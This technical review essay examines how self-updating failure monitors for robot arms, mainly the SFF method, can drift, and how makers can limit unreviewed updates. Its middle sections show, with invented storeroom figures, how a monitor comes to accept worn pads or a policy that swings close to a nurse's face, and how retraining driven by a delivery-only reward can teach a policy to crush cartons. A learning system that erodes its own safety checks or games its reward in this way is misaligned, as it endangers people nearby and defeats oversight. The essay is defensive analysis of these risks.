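A badly ranked score can have a worse effect than that. In the worn-pad example, deliveries score up to 0.8 on slip alone. To keep false alarms rare, the rule has to raise the threshold to about 0.8, and the monitor then misses both dropped items. Unsafe fetches that happen to succeed raise the threshold in the same way, as the next section explains.

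### Refitting the readout after every episode

The monitor has to change the score to repair the ranking. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), does this by refitting only the readout.

SFF starts as an ordinary failure monitor which, like SAFE, learns before deployment from labelled successes and failures. In the simulated tests, 140 episodes trained its network and another 60 set its first threshold. Each time the policy produces a new chunk of movements, SFF compresses the policy's activations to 128 numbers and passes these, together with the share of the time limit that has passed, through two layers that never change after deployment. To the 128 results it adds a constant and the same time share, which makes 130 features. The score is

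s = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ₁₃₀z₁₃₀

where the z's are the features and the θ's are the readout's weights. SFF raises an alarm if the highest score so far in the episode exceeds the threshold.

When the episode ends, SFF receives a label y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. It then chooses the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

Σₖ ρ^(age of episode k) × [average of (yₖ − score)² over episode k] + a‖θ − θ̄‖² + δ‖θ‖²

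The first part favours weights that give scores near 1 in failing episodes and near 0 in successful ones. Averaging within each episode stops long failures from counting more than short successes. The factor ρ = 0.999 reduces an episode's influence with each later episode, halving it after about 690 episodes, or ten weeks at ten fetches a day.

The second part pulls the weights towards θ̄, the weights the maker set. Jadhav and colleagues call this pull the *anchor*. It keeps a few unusual episodes from changing the score too much, and it may also be a useful safeguard, which a later section considers. The last part, with δ = 0.001, is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable.

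The best weights have an exact formula:

θ = (A + (a + δ)I)⁻¹ (b + aθ̄)

A is a table of how the features vary together, b is a running total of the features in failing episodes, and I is the identity matrix. The fading described above applies to both A and b. The robot stores only A and b, not recordings of past episodes, so the monitor's memory use never grows.

To see how the anchor works, suppose a monitor has a single weight, its only feature always equals 1, the maker's weight is 0.2 and a is 10. Without fading and δ, the formula becomes θ = (failures + 10 × 0.2) / (episodes + 10). If 6 of the first 10 episodes fail, the weight rises to 8/20 = 0.4. If 60 of the first 100 fail, it reaches 62/110, or about 0.56. The maker's setting counts as much as ten episodes, so it has the most influence at first and matters less later. With 130 weights, the same calculation can also change which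 features count most, and so correct the ranking.

Engineers call this kind of step-by-step fitting *recursive least squares*. *Continuous Online Fault Detection for Mobile Robots via Adaptive Edge Models* (Levy, Verstaevel and colleagues, 2026) uses it. According to Jadhav and colleagues, the paper's method updates a small fault detector, distilled from a larger model, and restores its performance after kinds of mechanical wear that are new to it. Such wear resembles the worn-pad problem more than a change of task does. However, a fault detector checks whether the machine is working properly, while SFF predicts whether the task will fail, which can happen even with an arm in perfect condition if it brings the wrong gloves.

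### A threshold that learns only from successes

SFF moves its threshold τ with the rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues analysed, but only after successful episodes:

τ(next) = τ(now) + 0.05 × (e − 0.1)

A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success with no alarm lowers it by 0.005. After N successes, the false-alarm rate is within 21/N of the 10% target, so it could be as high as 31% after 100 successes and about 12% after 1,000. The storeroom arm would take more than three months to reach 1,000 successes.

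Restricting the rule to successful episodes lets the monitor catch far more failures. If the rule applied to all episodes and 40% of them failed, it would allow alarms in only about 10 of every 100 episodes, so at least 30 of the 40 failures would go undetected. When Jadhav and colleagues applied the rule to all episodes on the tasks they had used to design SFF, it caught 29% of failures, compared with 94% for the success-only rule, while false alarms fell from 8.2% to 0.5%. Even setting the threshold therefore requires a reliable record of which episodes succeeded.

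SFF takes little time and memory to run. On one processor core of a Jetson Orin Nano, each score took a median of 2.18 milliseconds, about twice as long as with a frozen monitor, while the policy produced a new chunk only every half-second. Refitting the weights after an episode took 3.8 milliseconds, and the monitor used 1 megabyte of memory. An alternative that stored every labelled example and retrained from scratch took up to 13.8 seconds for one refit. These times exclude running the policy, whose activations SFF reuses.

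### Five simulated tests

Jadhav and colleagues designed SFF on one set of simulated tasks, fixed its settings, and then tested it once on each of five other sets. The policy was SmolVLA, a small open VLA. After 200 normal episodes, conditions changed without warning every 60 episodes. The changes included dimmer light, recoloured objects, a camera moved by a few centimetres and slippery gripper fingers.

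They measured AUROC within each task, so that a monitor could not score well just by recognising hard tasks. They also ignored scores from after the time at which the task's shortest successful episode ended. Simulated failures always run until the time limit, so a monitor could otherwise identify them by elapsed time alone. The table shows AUROC for episodes 21 to 60 after each change.

| Simulated tasks | Frozen | Reset when drift detected | Novelty score, no labels | SFF |
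|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.736 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.805 | 0.748 |
| Seven other kinds of change | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.802 |
| Design tasks with new random seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.756 | 0.752 |
| Design tasks with a retrained policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.629 | 0.656 |

SFF beat the frozen monitor in four of the five tests, by a modest 0.02 to 0.05. In the ten long tasks, which the researchers had named in advance as their main test, the 95% confidence interval for the gain just reaches zero.

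The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance from recorded successes, so it needs no labels after deployment. It clearly beat SFF in the kitchen but did worse than the frozen monitor in the long tasks, so a maker could not rely on it everywhere. A version of SFF without the anchor, whose readout started from the 200 normal episodes, also did slightly better than SFF in four of the five tests.

Two of the tests included slippery fingers, the closest match to worn pads. The researchers cut the fingers' friction to a tenth or less of its normal value, and SFF gained 0.03 in one test and 0.05 in the other. In one episode, chosen as an illustration, SFF raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds. The frozen monitor never did, because its score peaked at 0.71, below its threshold of 0.73. The friction changed all at once, so neither test shows how SFF performs under months of gradual wear.

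False alarms stayed near the target, at 8% to 9% overall and 10% to 12% in the first 20 episodes after a change. They rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. The frozen monitor, which had the same moving threshold, also did badly in that case, at 14% to 28%. Between 45% and 78% of episodes failed under the double change, which left fewer successes for correcting the threshold.

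SFF also caught more failures by the end of the episode. In one test it caught about 92%, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor, at almost the same false-alarm rate. Some of that difference probably comes from how SFF uses elapsed time. Both monitors take elapsed time as an input, but only SFF's readout can weight it directly, so SFF can more easily raise an alarm just because a task is taking too long. In the long tasks, SFF caught 48% of failures and the frozen monitor caught 39% if we count only alarms raised before the task's shortest successful run would have ended.

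### Recorded runs on real arms

The real-robot evidence comes from 434 recorded runs of inexpensive SO-101 arms controlled by four VLAs. A person had labelled every run a success or a failure. Jadhav and colleagues recovered the activations by feeding each recording back through the policy that had produced it. They then arranged the runs in sequences that switched, without warning, to a second task or to another version of the policy. Each monitor began with only 15 runs of the first task. The table gives AUROC for all runs after the switch.

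| Policy | Runs | Frozen | Full reset at the switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| All four, equally weighted | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

The gain is larger than in simulation and appears with every policy, but it is not immediate. In the first ten runs after a switch, SFF and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor scored 0.51. An updating monitor therefore gives no extra protection just after a change, when nobody yet knows how the robot will behave.

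Learning can also make a monitor worse when nothing changes. Before the switch, SFF scored 0.56, the frozen monitor 0.62 and a frozen version of SAFE 0.68. With so few runs, the updates seem to have added more noise than information. If the storeroom arm kept the same tasks, pads and lighting, the clinic would do better with a frozen monitor.

No robot has yet run SFF live. Replay is a fair way to test a monitor that only watches, since the policy would have produced nearly the same activations in a live run, but it can't show what happens when alarms change what the robot or the staff do next. The real runs also don't test the 10% false-alarm target, because five calibration runs are too few for it, so the researchers aimed for 50%.

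The fastest learning also came from policies that failed often. The researchers used only tasks with at least seven failures, and each policy had about 30 runs, so even the most reliable policies failed in roughly a quarter of their runs. In simulation, the failure rate ranged from 12% to 81% across conditions. If the storeroom arm fails in 2% of its fetches, it will usually fail at most once in 30 fetches. It would need about 375 fetches, or more than five weeks at ten a day, to produce seven or eight failures. An improvement that took SFF 30 runs in the laboratory could take much longer in the storeroom.

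### Why resets did worse

Resetting the monitor for a new task did worse than SFF in every comparison. In simulation, a monitor that reset itself whenever it detected drift was worse at ranking failures than one that never changed. Its drift test was slow, with a median delay of 17 episodes on the design tasks.

Better timing did not solve the problem. In one check, restoring the maker's readout at the exact moment of each change lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.09 in simulation and by 0.03 on the real runs. On the real arms, a full reset at the right moment scored about 0.04 lower than SFF. This comparison is the most relevant one for a clinic, which normally knows when it has given the arm a new task, and it shows a much smaller advantage for SFF than the comparison with a frozen monitor.

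A reset throws away labels that are still useful. In another check, a readout that learned only from episodes under the current conditions did worse than the frozen monitor in four of the five simulated tests, even though it could also use later episodes. Turning off the fading of old episodes made almost no difference to SFF. What the storeroom monitor learned while the pads were new may therefore still help it after they wear.

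### Updating the whole network

Training more of the network did not help either. Jadhav and colleagues first built a version of SFF that trained every layer after deployment. Its hidden layers changed by only 0.2% to 2.8% over a long series of episodes, and it never clearly beat the frozen monitor. On the real runs, it scored about 0.10 lower than SFF.

That result concerns only one training method, and a variant with an extra forecasting output beat SFF by 0.775 to 0.752 on the design tasks with new seeds. But other evidence also supports caution. Jadhav and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that kept adapting to unlabelled data often became less accurate than a network that never adapted.

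Whole-network learning is more promising when feedback arrives constantly. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) updates every layer of a network that models how a machine moves. The machine's motion provides the feedback a moment later, and a conformal rule sets the safety margin. The guarantee again holds only over the long run. A failure monitor gets one label per episode, very little information for adjusting thousands of weights. It therefore makes sense to update only the readout.

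### Changing the score and the threshold together

When the score changes, the old threshold may no longer fit it. Tumu and colleagues built AdaptNC to handle this problem in movement forecasts. It draws a region around the robot's predicted position and checks whether the true position falls inside. A drone with a weak rotor, for example, may keep drifting left. A method that can change only the threshold has to enlarge the region in every direction until it reaches far enough left, and most of the added space is useless.

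AdaptNC changes the region's shape instead. It collects recent forecast errors, giving the newest more weight when conditions are changing quickly. It then draws a many-sided shape around the most densely packed 90% or so of them. The new score measures how far the true position lies outside that shape.

A threshold that suited the old shape can be far too high or too low for the new one, a problem Tumu and colleagues call *coverage shock*. AdaptNC therefore recalculates the scores of recent observations with the new shape and reruns the threshold rule on them. SFF has no such step because it stores no past episodes, so its threshold adjusts only as new successes arrive.

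In simulated tests with a drone whose motors gradually weakened, AdaptNC's regions contained the true position 92.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. Without the recalculation, they contained it 80.1% of the time. A method that changed only the threshold reached 87.4%, with regions eleven times as large. Changing the threshold took under 0.1 milliseconds per step. Changing the shape took about 100 milliseconds on a desktop computer, but AdaptNC did this only once every 20 to 100 steps.

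About a quarter of the time, AdaptNC's region was so large that it excluded nothing, compared with about a fifth of the time for the threshold-only method. Such a region can never be wrong, so it counts towards the 90% target even though it gives no warning. Tumu and colleagues suggest that the robot could treat these moments as a sign of major change and switch to its fallback. An arm that did this under constant drift might spend a quarter of its time stopped.

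### Labels that the robot can measure

AdaptNC needs no person to label its data, because the robot can measure where it went. Several other methods also learn from the robot's own measurements. *RoughSense* (2026) describes a rover that uses a three-dimensional scan to predict how much the ground ahead will shake it, then corrects the prediction with its motion sensor, again by recursive least squares. Cao and Bansal update their dustpan monitor from the difference between each forecast and the next camera image. Their monitor starts with the largest allowance for error that its calibration data supports, reduces it as evidence accumulates, and never raises it above the starting value.

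The robot gets these labels automatically within moments, but they only measure whether it moved as predicted. A forecast can be accurate even when a vial is about to fall. If the arm regularly squeezes cartons too hard, a monitor that learns from its forecast errors will become good at predicting crushed cartons. To learn what counts as failure, the monitor needs labels that record whether the task succeeded.

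### Who labels the outcome?

In the storeroom, the nurse is the obvious person to label the robot's fetches. She can press a button when the wrong item arrives, but she is busy, and some fetches happen when nobody is there. Jadhav and colleagues tested how wrong, missing or late labels affect SFF's ranking. The table shows the change in AUROC.

| Problem with the labels | Simulated tests | Real runs |
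|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong | −0.020 to −0.005 | −0.014 |
| 20% wrong | −0.038 to −0.006 | −0.036 |
| Half missing | −0.022 to +0.003 | −0.060 |
| Five episodes late | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.021 |

Late labels did little harm, but wrong labels hurt performance in every test. Missing labels mattered most on the real arms, where SFF had few labels to begin with. Losing half of them removed about half of SFF's advantage over the frozen monitor.

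These results are probably optimistic for a clinic. The researchers changed only the labels that the readout used, so the threshold still had correct ones. They also picked which labels to make wrong at random, whereas a nurse's mistakes would follow a pattern. She would always notice a missing box but almost never notice a hairline crack in a vial, so the monitor would keep learning that cracked vials are successes.

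A clinic could use sensors for part of the job. A scale under the tray could confirm that something of the right weight had arrived, and a barcode reader could identify it, but neither would detect the crack.

A learned judge could examine the camera images instead. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision-language model for detecting failures in tasks described in words. Such models are often too slow to raise an alarm in time, but a judge that only labels finished episodes can take several seconds. Memory is a tighter constraint on a small board. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) describes a much smaller judge of a robot's progress, with about a million parameters on top of a fixed image network. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 6.1 milliseconds per image, though the test covered only the moments when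 a robot moves from one skill to the next.

Even an accurate judge would give the storeroom monitor mostly false examples of failure. Suppose 2% of fetches fail and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both successes and failures. In 1,000 fetches, it correctly labels 19 of the 20 failures but mislabels 49 of the 980 successes as failures. So 49 of the 68 "failures" the monitor learns from, or 72%, are really successes. The laboratory tests with wrong labels don't show this problem because failures were much more common in them. Drift will also make the judge less accurate if it is frozen, and if it learns, it needs labels of its own.

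Labels become even scarcer if the monitor can stop the arm, because when an alarm stops a fetch, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. SFF's design assumes that the monitor only watches, so every episode runs to its end. In one simulated check, the researchers withheld the labels of about half the episodes with alarms, as if the robot had stopped, and the ranking hardly changed. But here too, they used the full set of labels for the threshold.

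If every alarm stopped the arm, no episode with an alarm could count as a success, so SFF's rule would never raise the threshold. Each success without an alarm would still lower it by 0.005. A threshold of 0.7 would fall to 0.4 after 60 such successes, about a week's work in the storeroom, and would keep falling until the arm stopped on almost every fetch. The nurse could prevent this by recording which stops seemed unnecessary, but she would have to guess how each stopped fetch would have ended.

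## How a self-updating monitor comes to accept bad behaviour

A monitor that updates itself can end up accepting behaviour that its maker would have rejected, even if every part of the software works as designed. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Normal behaviour changes, so the reference has to change with it.
2. A disconnected monitor learns from the same behaviour and sensors that it is meant to judge.
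3. Acceptable change and slow deterioration can produce the same data.
4. Nobody outside the robot separates the two.

If all four premises are true, a monitor that adapts to acceptable change will also come to accept some deterioration as normal. The conclusion no longer follows if a maker can make any one premise false, so each is worth testing separately.

### Does the reference have to change?

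*Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that monitors need updating. It describes a monitor for a small platform that hangs from four motor-driven cables. While the platform is still, the monitor detects gusts of wind by measuring the Mahalanobis distance between the motors' torque and a short stretch of calm data from the start of the session. Over several hours the torque drifts, probably because of changes in temperature, and the monitor starts to register calm air as wind.

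The fourteen tests, most of them twelve hours long, used a fan to make the gusts. A monitor with a fixed reference correctly passed calm periods only 53.8% of the time on average, and only 0.2% of the time in one ten-hour test. A version that updated its reference passed them 95.4% of the time on average, and 99.7% in that test. Updating removed most of the false alarms, and both versions caught every gust.

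An outdated reference can also hide faults. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the temperature of a ship's motor with a model's prediction. If the crew fits better cooling fans, a healthy motor runs cooler than predicted. If the motor later overheats, its temperature may only rise to the predicted level, so the monitor raises no alarm.

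Worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators work also undermine a calibrated limit on false alarms, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns.

But the limit on what is allowed can stay fixed when what is usual changes. If the maker has tested glass vials and found that any slip under 2 millimetres is safe, even with worn pads, it can fix the limit at 2 millimetres. Similarly, conventional protection on ship motors shuts the motor down at a fixed temperature, and the learned monitor is meant to give an earlier warning.

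Fixed limits work for slip, distance, force and temperature, because engineers can test which values cause harm. They work less well for the Mahalanobis distance of a VLA's activations, because a broken vial and freshly painted walls might produce the same distance. Engineers therefore have good reason to update the limits on learned scores, but little reason to update physical ones.

### Learning from its own verdicts

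The cable robot's monitor selects its own training data. When the average distance over the last second is between 75% and 100% of the threshold, the monitor refits its reference to the latest samples it classed as normal. This worked because a gust pushes the distance past the threshold at once, while the drift is slow and smooth. A fraying cable might also cause a slow, smooth change, but Garrido and colleagues tested only gusts, and their longest test lasted 20 hours.

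Sensors can also be at fault. *Staying Alive* (2025), which studies neural networks that keep adjusting to a changing machine, describes a case in which a sensor drifts and the updated network learns to predict the faulty readings. The mismatch that would have revealed the fault then disappears. The paper recommends combining updates with fault detection and data checks.

A robot can avoid this problem if it has a second, independent sensor. Li, Yang and colleagues gave the base joint of a real SO-101 arm a 10-degree error that its joint readings did not show (*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, 2026). When the gripper is 20 centimetres from the base, an error of that size moves it about 35 millimetres, enough to miss a vial. Their method, ACTUS, estimated the error at 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera's images.

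ACTUS uses a frozen world model trained on images from the arm's camera. After each movement, it compares what the camera showed with what the model predicts for a correct movement. It also predicts what the camera would show if a fault had rotated, weakened or strengthened the movement, and finds the fault that best matches the images. If the evidence is strong enough, ACTUS raises an alarm and adjusts later commands to cancel the fault. On the real arm, this cut the median error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, about the same as when the arm repeats a reach with no fault.

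In simulation, Li and colleagues compared ACTUS with five methods that let the world model, or a small correction to it, keep learning. On one task, faults cut the success rate from 87% to 65%. ACTUS brought it back to 86%, but the best of the five learning methods reached only 67%. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods may have absorbed the fault into their predictions, which would fit the argument above. In this test, ACTUS pooled evidence from 50 attempts with the same fault, which would take the storeroom arm five days. But on another task, a single simulated robot got most of the possible benefit within sixteen attempts.

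So a disconnected monitor does not have to rely on the sensors it is checking. But ACTUS avoids the problem partly because its world model never changes. On the real arm, it also needed reference movements from the same session, made while the researchers knew that the arm was sound. Without them, a fault smaller than the ordinary variation between sessions stays hidden, however much data the arm collects that day. In the storeroom, somebody would have to check the arm before it made its reference movements, or the reference would include months of wear.

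### Telling wear from a cold morning

Some harmless changes look just like damage. A monitor can estimate the wear in a robot's joint from its friction, which affects the torque the motor needs to keep the joint moving. But friction also depends on temperature and load. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026), in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, cite a finding that a 50-degree temperature difference changes a joint's friction parameters by 40% to 60%. Standard industrial robots have no temperature sensors in their gearboxes.

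*On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, a thesis based on measurements of robot joints, found that temperature and load change friction about as much as wear does. In accelerated wear tests, Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, found that uncertainty about temperature and load caused larger changes than wear. A monitor that has only torque readings may therefore be unable to tell the effect of a worn gear from that of low temperature. A better update rule would not help, because the limit that Wan and colleagues proved applies to situations that sensors cannot tell apart.

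Better measurements would help the monitor tell wear from harmless changes. Bauer and colleagues estimated the temperature of a gearbox's grease from a cheap sensor on the housing, with an average error of 1.3 degrees. If friction changes evenly with temperature, that error corresponds to only 1% to 1.6% of friction. Bittencourt and Axelsson also got reliable estimates of wear despite the uncertainty, by moving the joint at chosen constant speeds and fitting a model of friction to the results. To choose the right measurements, though, the maker has to know in advance which harmless changes could be mistaken for wear.

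Engineers can also use time to separate faults from harmless changes. For the ship motors, Tveten and Stakkeland define a fault as a large rise in temperature within a few hours, and drift as a smaller change, up or down, that lasts more than a day. Their drift detector multiplies the average deviation since a possible change by the square root of the number of minutes since then. A deviation of 8 degrees for 100 minutes scores 8 × 10 = 80, and so does 1 degree for 6,400 minutes, about four and a half days. To avoid treating a fault as drift, the detector can ignore changes that began too recently. Once the detector finds drift, the monitor corrects its predictions by the new average deviation.

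A rule that classes small, lasting changes as drift and corrects for them suits motors that overheat within hours, but it would be wrong for gripper pads. Pad wear is small at first and lasts for months, so the rule would correct for it as drift.

Even a frozen reference can miss slow change. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) simulated four robots that run, walk or hop, and added a slowly growing error to their velocity readings. A learned model predicted each next state, and detectors compared its prediction errors with a baseline from before the drift. The detectors almost always raised an alarm when the drift was faster than a certain rate, and almost never did when it was slower. At one rate, a one-legged robot fell after an average of 25 steps without any detector raising an alarm, although this robot often fell even with almost no drift.

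Hong's runs lasted at most 700 steps after the drift began, so some of the slower drifts might have become detectable later. Steady deterioration should eventually stand out against a fixed baseline, but it may never do so if the baseline moves too.

Methods that add up small deviations over time, such as CUSUM, might catch slow changes sooner. *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that they have an advantage as mechanical degradation builds up. In Hong's tests, however, CUSUM had a false-alarm rate above 95% even without drift, because the model's errors were never steady. Such methods need a stable baseline, which a robot that handles different items all day may not provide.

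### Who else could notice?

The ship motors also show how much an outside reviewer can add. On several ships, the measured temperatures suddenly shifted. In one example they fell about 7 degrees below the model's predictions and stayed there. Nobody could tell why from the temperature readings alone. People later traced the change to maintenance that had altered the cooling. They had data from 45 motors on 15 ships and could find out what maintenance had been done. A disconnected monitor has data from one robot and usually no record of maintenance.

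A technician may visit the storeroom arm once a year and measure the pads with a gauge, which would answer the question that the slip data leaves open. But at ten fetches a day, the monitor could update itself 3,650 times between visits. The nurse is there much more often but cannot see the difference between 1.4 and 1.6 millimetres of slip.

A monitor that has learned to accept worn pads will seem to have improved if the maker's engineers look only at the false-alarm rate. Somebody needs to compare the monitor's current standard with the original one. This is possible without a network connection but less likely to happen, and a connection does not guarantee it.

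### A running average that follows the wear

How much deterioration a monitor comes to accept as normal depends on its update rule. Two examples, calculated from invented storeroom figures rather than experimental data, show how large the effect can be.

In the first example, the monitor keeps a running average of slip, which starts at 1.0 millimetre. It accepts a fetch if the slip is within a radius r of the average, here 0.4 millimetres. After each accepted fetch, it moves the average a small part of the way towards the new value:

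average(next) = average(now) + (slip − average(now)) / n

An accepted slip is never more than r from the average, so one fetch can move the average by at most r/n, and i fetches can move it by at most i × r/n. With n = 100, one fetch can move the average by 0.004 millimetres. If the pads wear so that every fetch slips as far as the monitor allows, 300 fetches move the average by three radii, to 2.2 millimetres, without raising an alarm. The monitor then accepts slips of up to 2.6 millimetres, which is eight standard deviations above the original average. At ten fetches a day, this takes a month.

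Real wear is unlikely to follow the limit so exactly, but slip can grow to any size without raising an alarm if it grows slowly enough. Suppose it grows by a steady 0.002 millimetres per fetch, ignoring the ordinary variation between fetches. The running average then stays about 0.2 millimetres behind, well inside the radius, and reaches 2.2 millimetres after about ten weeks. A frozen monitor would have started raising alarms after about three weeks, when the slip reached 1.4 millimetres.

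A monitor that remembers every accepted fetch moves much less. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse both kinds of average. If a monitor starts with n remembered episodes and gives all episodes equal weight, i more episodes can move its average by at most

r × ln(1 + i/n)

The average moves more slowly over time because each new episode is a smaller share of the total. With n = 100, 300 fetches can move the average by at most ln 4, or 1.39 radii. Moving it three radii would take about 1,900 fetches, or more than six months.

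However, this monitor is just as slow to follow harmless changes. After 1,000 fetches at 1.0 millimetre, 100 fetches at a harmless 1.2 millimetres would raise its average only to 1.02, compared with 1.13 for the running average. Kloft and Laskov point out that remembering everything defeats the purpose of an adaptive monitor. Their analysis also shows that an attacker could exploit unconstrained updating, and that outside constraints can limit the effect.

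A repair can also cause false alarms. If a technician fits new pads when the running average has reached 2.2 millimetres, slip falls back to about 1.0, which is now outside the accepted range. The monitor would raise an alarm on every good fetch. Because it learns only from fetches it accepts, it would not recover until somebody reset it.

### A threshold that gets used to a bad habit

In the second example, the policy learns to swing the arm close to the nurse's face on the way to the tray. The monitor scores each of these fetches 0.9. Every item arrives, so every fetch counts as a success. The threshold starts at 0.70 and follows Jadhav and colleagues' success-only rule, with the same step and 10% target as before. It therefore rises by 0.045 after an alarm and falls by 0.005 otherwise. The score stays fixed so that only the threshold changes.

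| Fetch | Threshold before the fetch | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.790 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.835 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.925 | 0.9 | No |

The alarms stop after five fetches, which is half a day's work. All five alarms were justified, but the rule counted them as false because the items arrived.

The alarms do come back from time to time. Each fetch without an alarm slightly lowers the threshold. After six of them it falls below 0.9, and the next swing sets off an alarm. In the long run, one dangerous swing in ten sets off an alarm, which is exactly the target rate. A nurse who hears the buzzer about once a day, and finds the right box in the tray each time, will probably learn to ignore it.

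The effect is worse for common habits than for rare ones. If fewer than one in ten successful fetches includes the swing, the alarms stay within the target and the threshold does not rise above 0.9. If half of them include it, only about one swing in five will set off an alarm. The higher threshold also hides unrelated problems. A failing grip that scores 0.85 would have set off an alarm at the original threshold, but not at 0.925.

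The previous section's tests used wrong labels, so they do not cover this case, where each item did arrive and every label is correct. Jadhav and colleagues' full method could make the problem worse because it also refits the score. It counts every swing as a success, which tends to lower the scores of later swings, although the pull towards the maker's weights slows this.

### When an alarm starts the retraining

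The policy and the monitor can also change together. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses an alarm to start retraining the policy. The robot's world model predicts the next 15 states and the reward, a number that measures how well the robot is doing its task. If the prediction error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot retrains both the world model and the policy while it keeps working. It uses only data from after the change, and stops retraining when the prediction errors, the reward and several internal measures have settled.

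The method can restore a damaged robot. In simulation, the researchers cut the speed of a four-legged robot's right hind leg to a third. The robot tripped and sometimes fell, but after an average of about four minutes of retraining, it walked steadily again. In one further run, the measures never settled and the system ended the attempt. The researchers also put socks on the rear wheels of a real model car. The reward fell by about 20% as the car skidded in corners, and the policy then learned to drive slightly slower.

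An alarm can stop either because the robot is behaving well again or because the world model has learned to predict its bad behaviour. Domberg and Schildbach guard against the second case by tracking the reward, but this works only if the reward covers everything that matters. For the car, it covered speed and collisions.

Suppose the storeroom arm is rewarded only for deliveries. If slipping items set off the alarm, retraining may teach the policy to squeeze so hard that it crushes some cartons. The world model learns to predict the tighter grip and the crushed cartons, the reward recovers because the items arrive, and the alarm stops. The retraining data contains no examples of the old grip.

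Slow wear might not set off an alarm, because the monitor compares errors with an average that rises as they grow. Even the socks barely changed the car's average prediction error, because averaging across all the readings mostly hid a sharp rise in the error for turning speed.

*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions after a change until the monitor has retrained on data from the new normal conditions. This avoids a run of false alarms, but it leaves the robot without an anomaly monitor when its behaviour is hardest to predict. The approach also assumes that the new conditions are normal, which nobody in the storeroom has checked.

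Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that their robots have to make a mistake several times before they learn to avoid it, and that this unpredictability usually rules the method out where safety matters. For an inspection robot with a damaged joint, they suggest adapting only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. The storeroom arm could follow the same rule by setting down whatever it is holding and waiting for somebody to fit new pads.

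## Ways to limit what the monitor can change without review

A maker that cannot watch a disconnected robot has to decide in advance which updates the robot may make alone. A change in what the monitor accepts is a *vetted change* if it meets either of two conditions:

- An authorised person, or a test that such a person set up in advance, approved that particular change.
- The change stays inside a range, and somebody tested every setting in that range beforehand.

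A tested range works well for a single physical quantity. Once the maker has tested glass vials up to the 2-millimetre slip limit, the monitor can move its slip threshold anywhere below that limit without review. This approach is impractical for a learned score because there are too many combinations of weights to test. The readout in Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF) has 130 weights, so testing every combination of ten values per weight would take 10¹³⁰ tests. Each change to such a score needs approval unless the maker can prove a limit on its effect.

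### Fixed limits around a learning monitor

The simplest safeguard is to let learning affect only the warnings. A gate around the monitor enforces fixed limits on distance, speed, force and slip, as in the Simplex designs described earlier, and no update on the robot can change those limits. In the earlier example, the alarms about swings near the nurse's face stopped after five fetches, but a 30-centimetre limit would still block the sixth swing.

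Fixed limits require extra testing by the maker, and the clinic loses some deliveries that would have ended well. They also miss errors that nobody can express as a number, such as most deliveries of the wrong drug. Finally, they depend on the hardware. If the brakes weaken, the gate miscalculates the gap the robot needs, even though nobody has changed the software.

A gate can also hide a decline in the policy. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. They want logs to distinguish the actions the policy proposed from those the robot carried out. If the gate blocked one swing a week in March and ten a day in June, someone should review the policy even if nobody has been hurt.

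### A cap on distance from the factory setting

The maker can also cap how far the monitor's reference moves. The running average in the earlier example followed the pad wear from 1.0 to 2.2 millimetres without an alarm. A cap would stop the average at, say, 1.4 millimetres. Since the monitor accepts slips up to 0.4 millimetres above the average, it could then never accept a slip of more than 1.8 millimetres. False alarms return once harmless drift passes the cap, but by then a person ought to be checking the pads.

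SFF has a feature that resembles a cap, the pull towards the maker's weights, but enough evidence can overwhelm it. The pull has a fixed weight a, which Jadhav and colleagues set to 10 or 100. Each episode counts 0.999 times as much as the one after it, so the evidence from a long history adds up to

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 episodes

The simplified monitor has a single weight and a feature that always equals 1. If the maker's version scores a swing near the nurse at 0.9, and every swing counts as a success because the item arrives, the score approaches 0.9 × a / (1,000 + a) after a long run of swings.

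| Weight of the pull (a) | Score after 100 swings | Score in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

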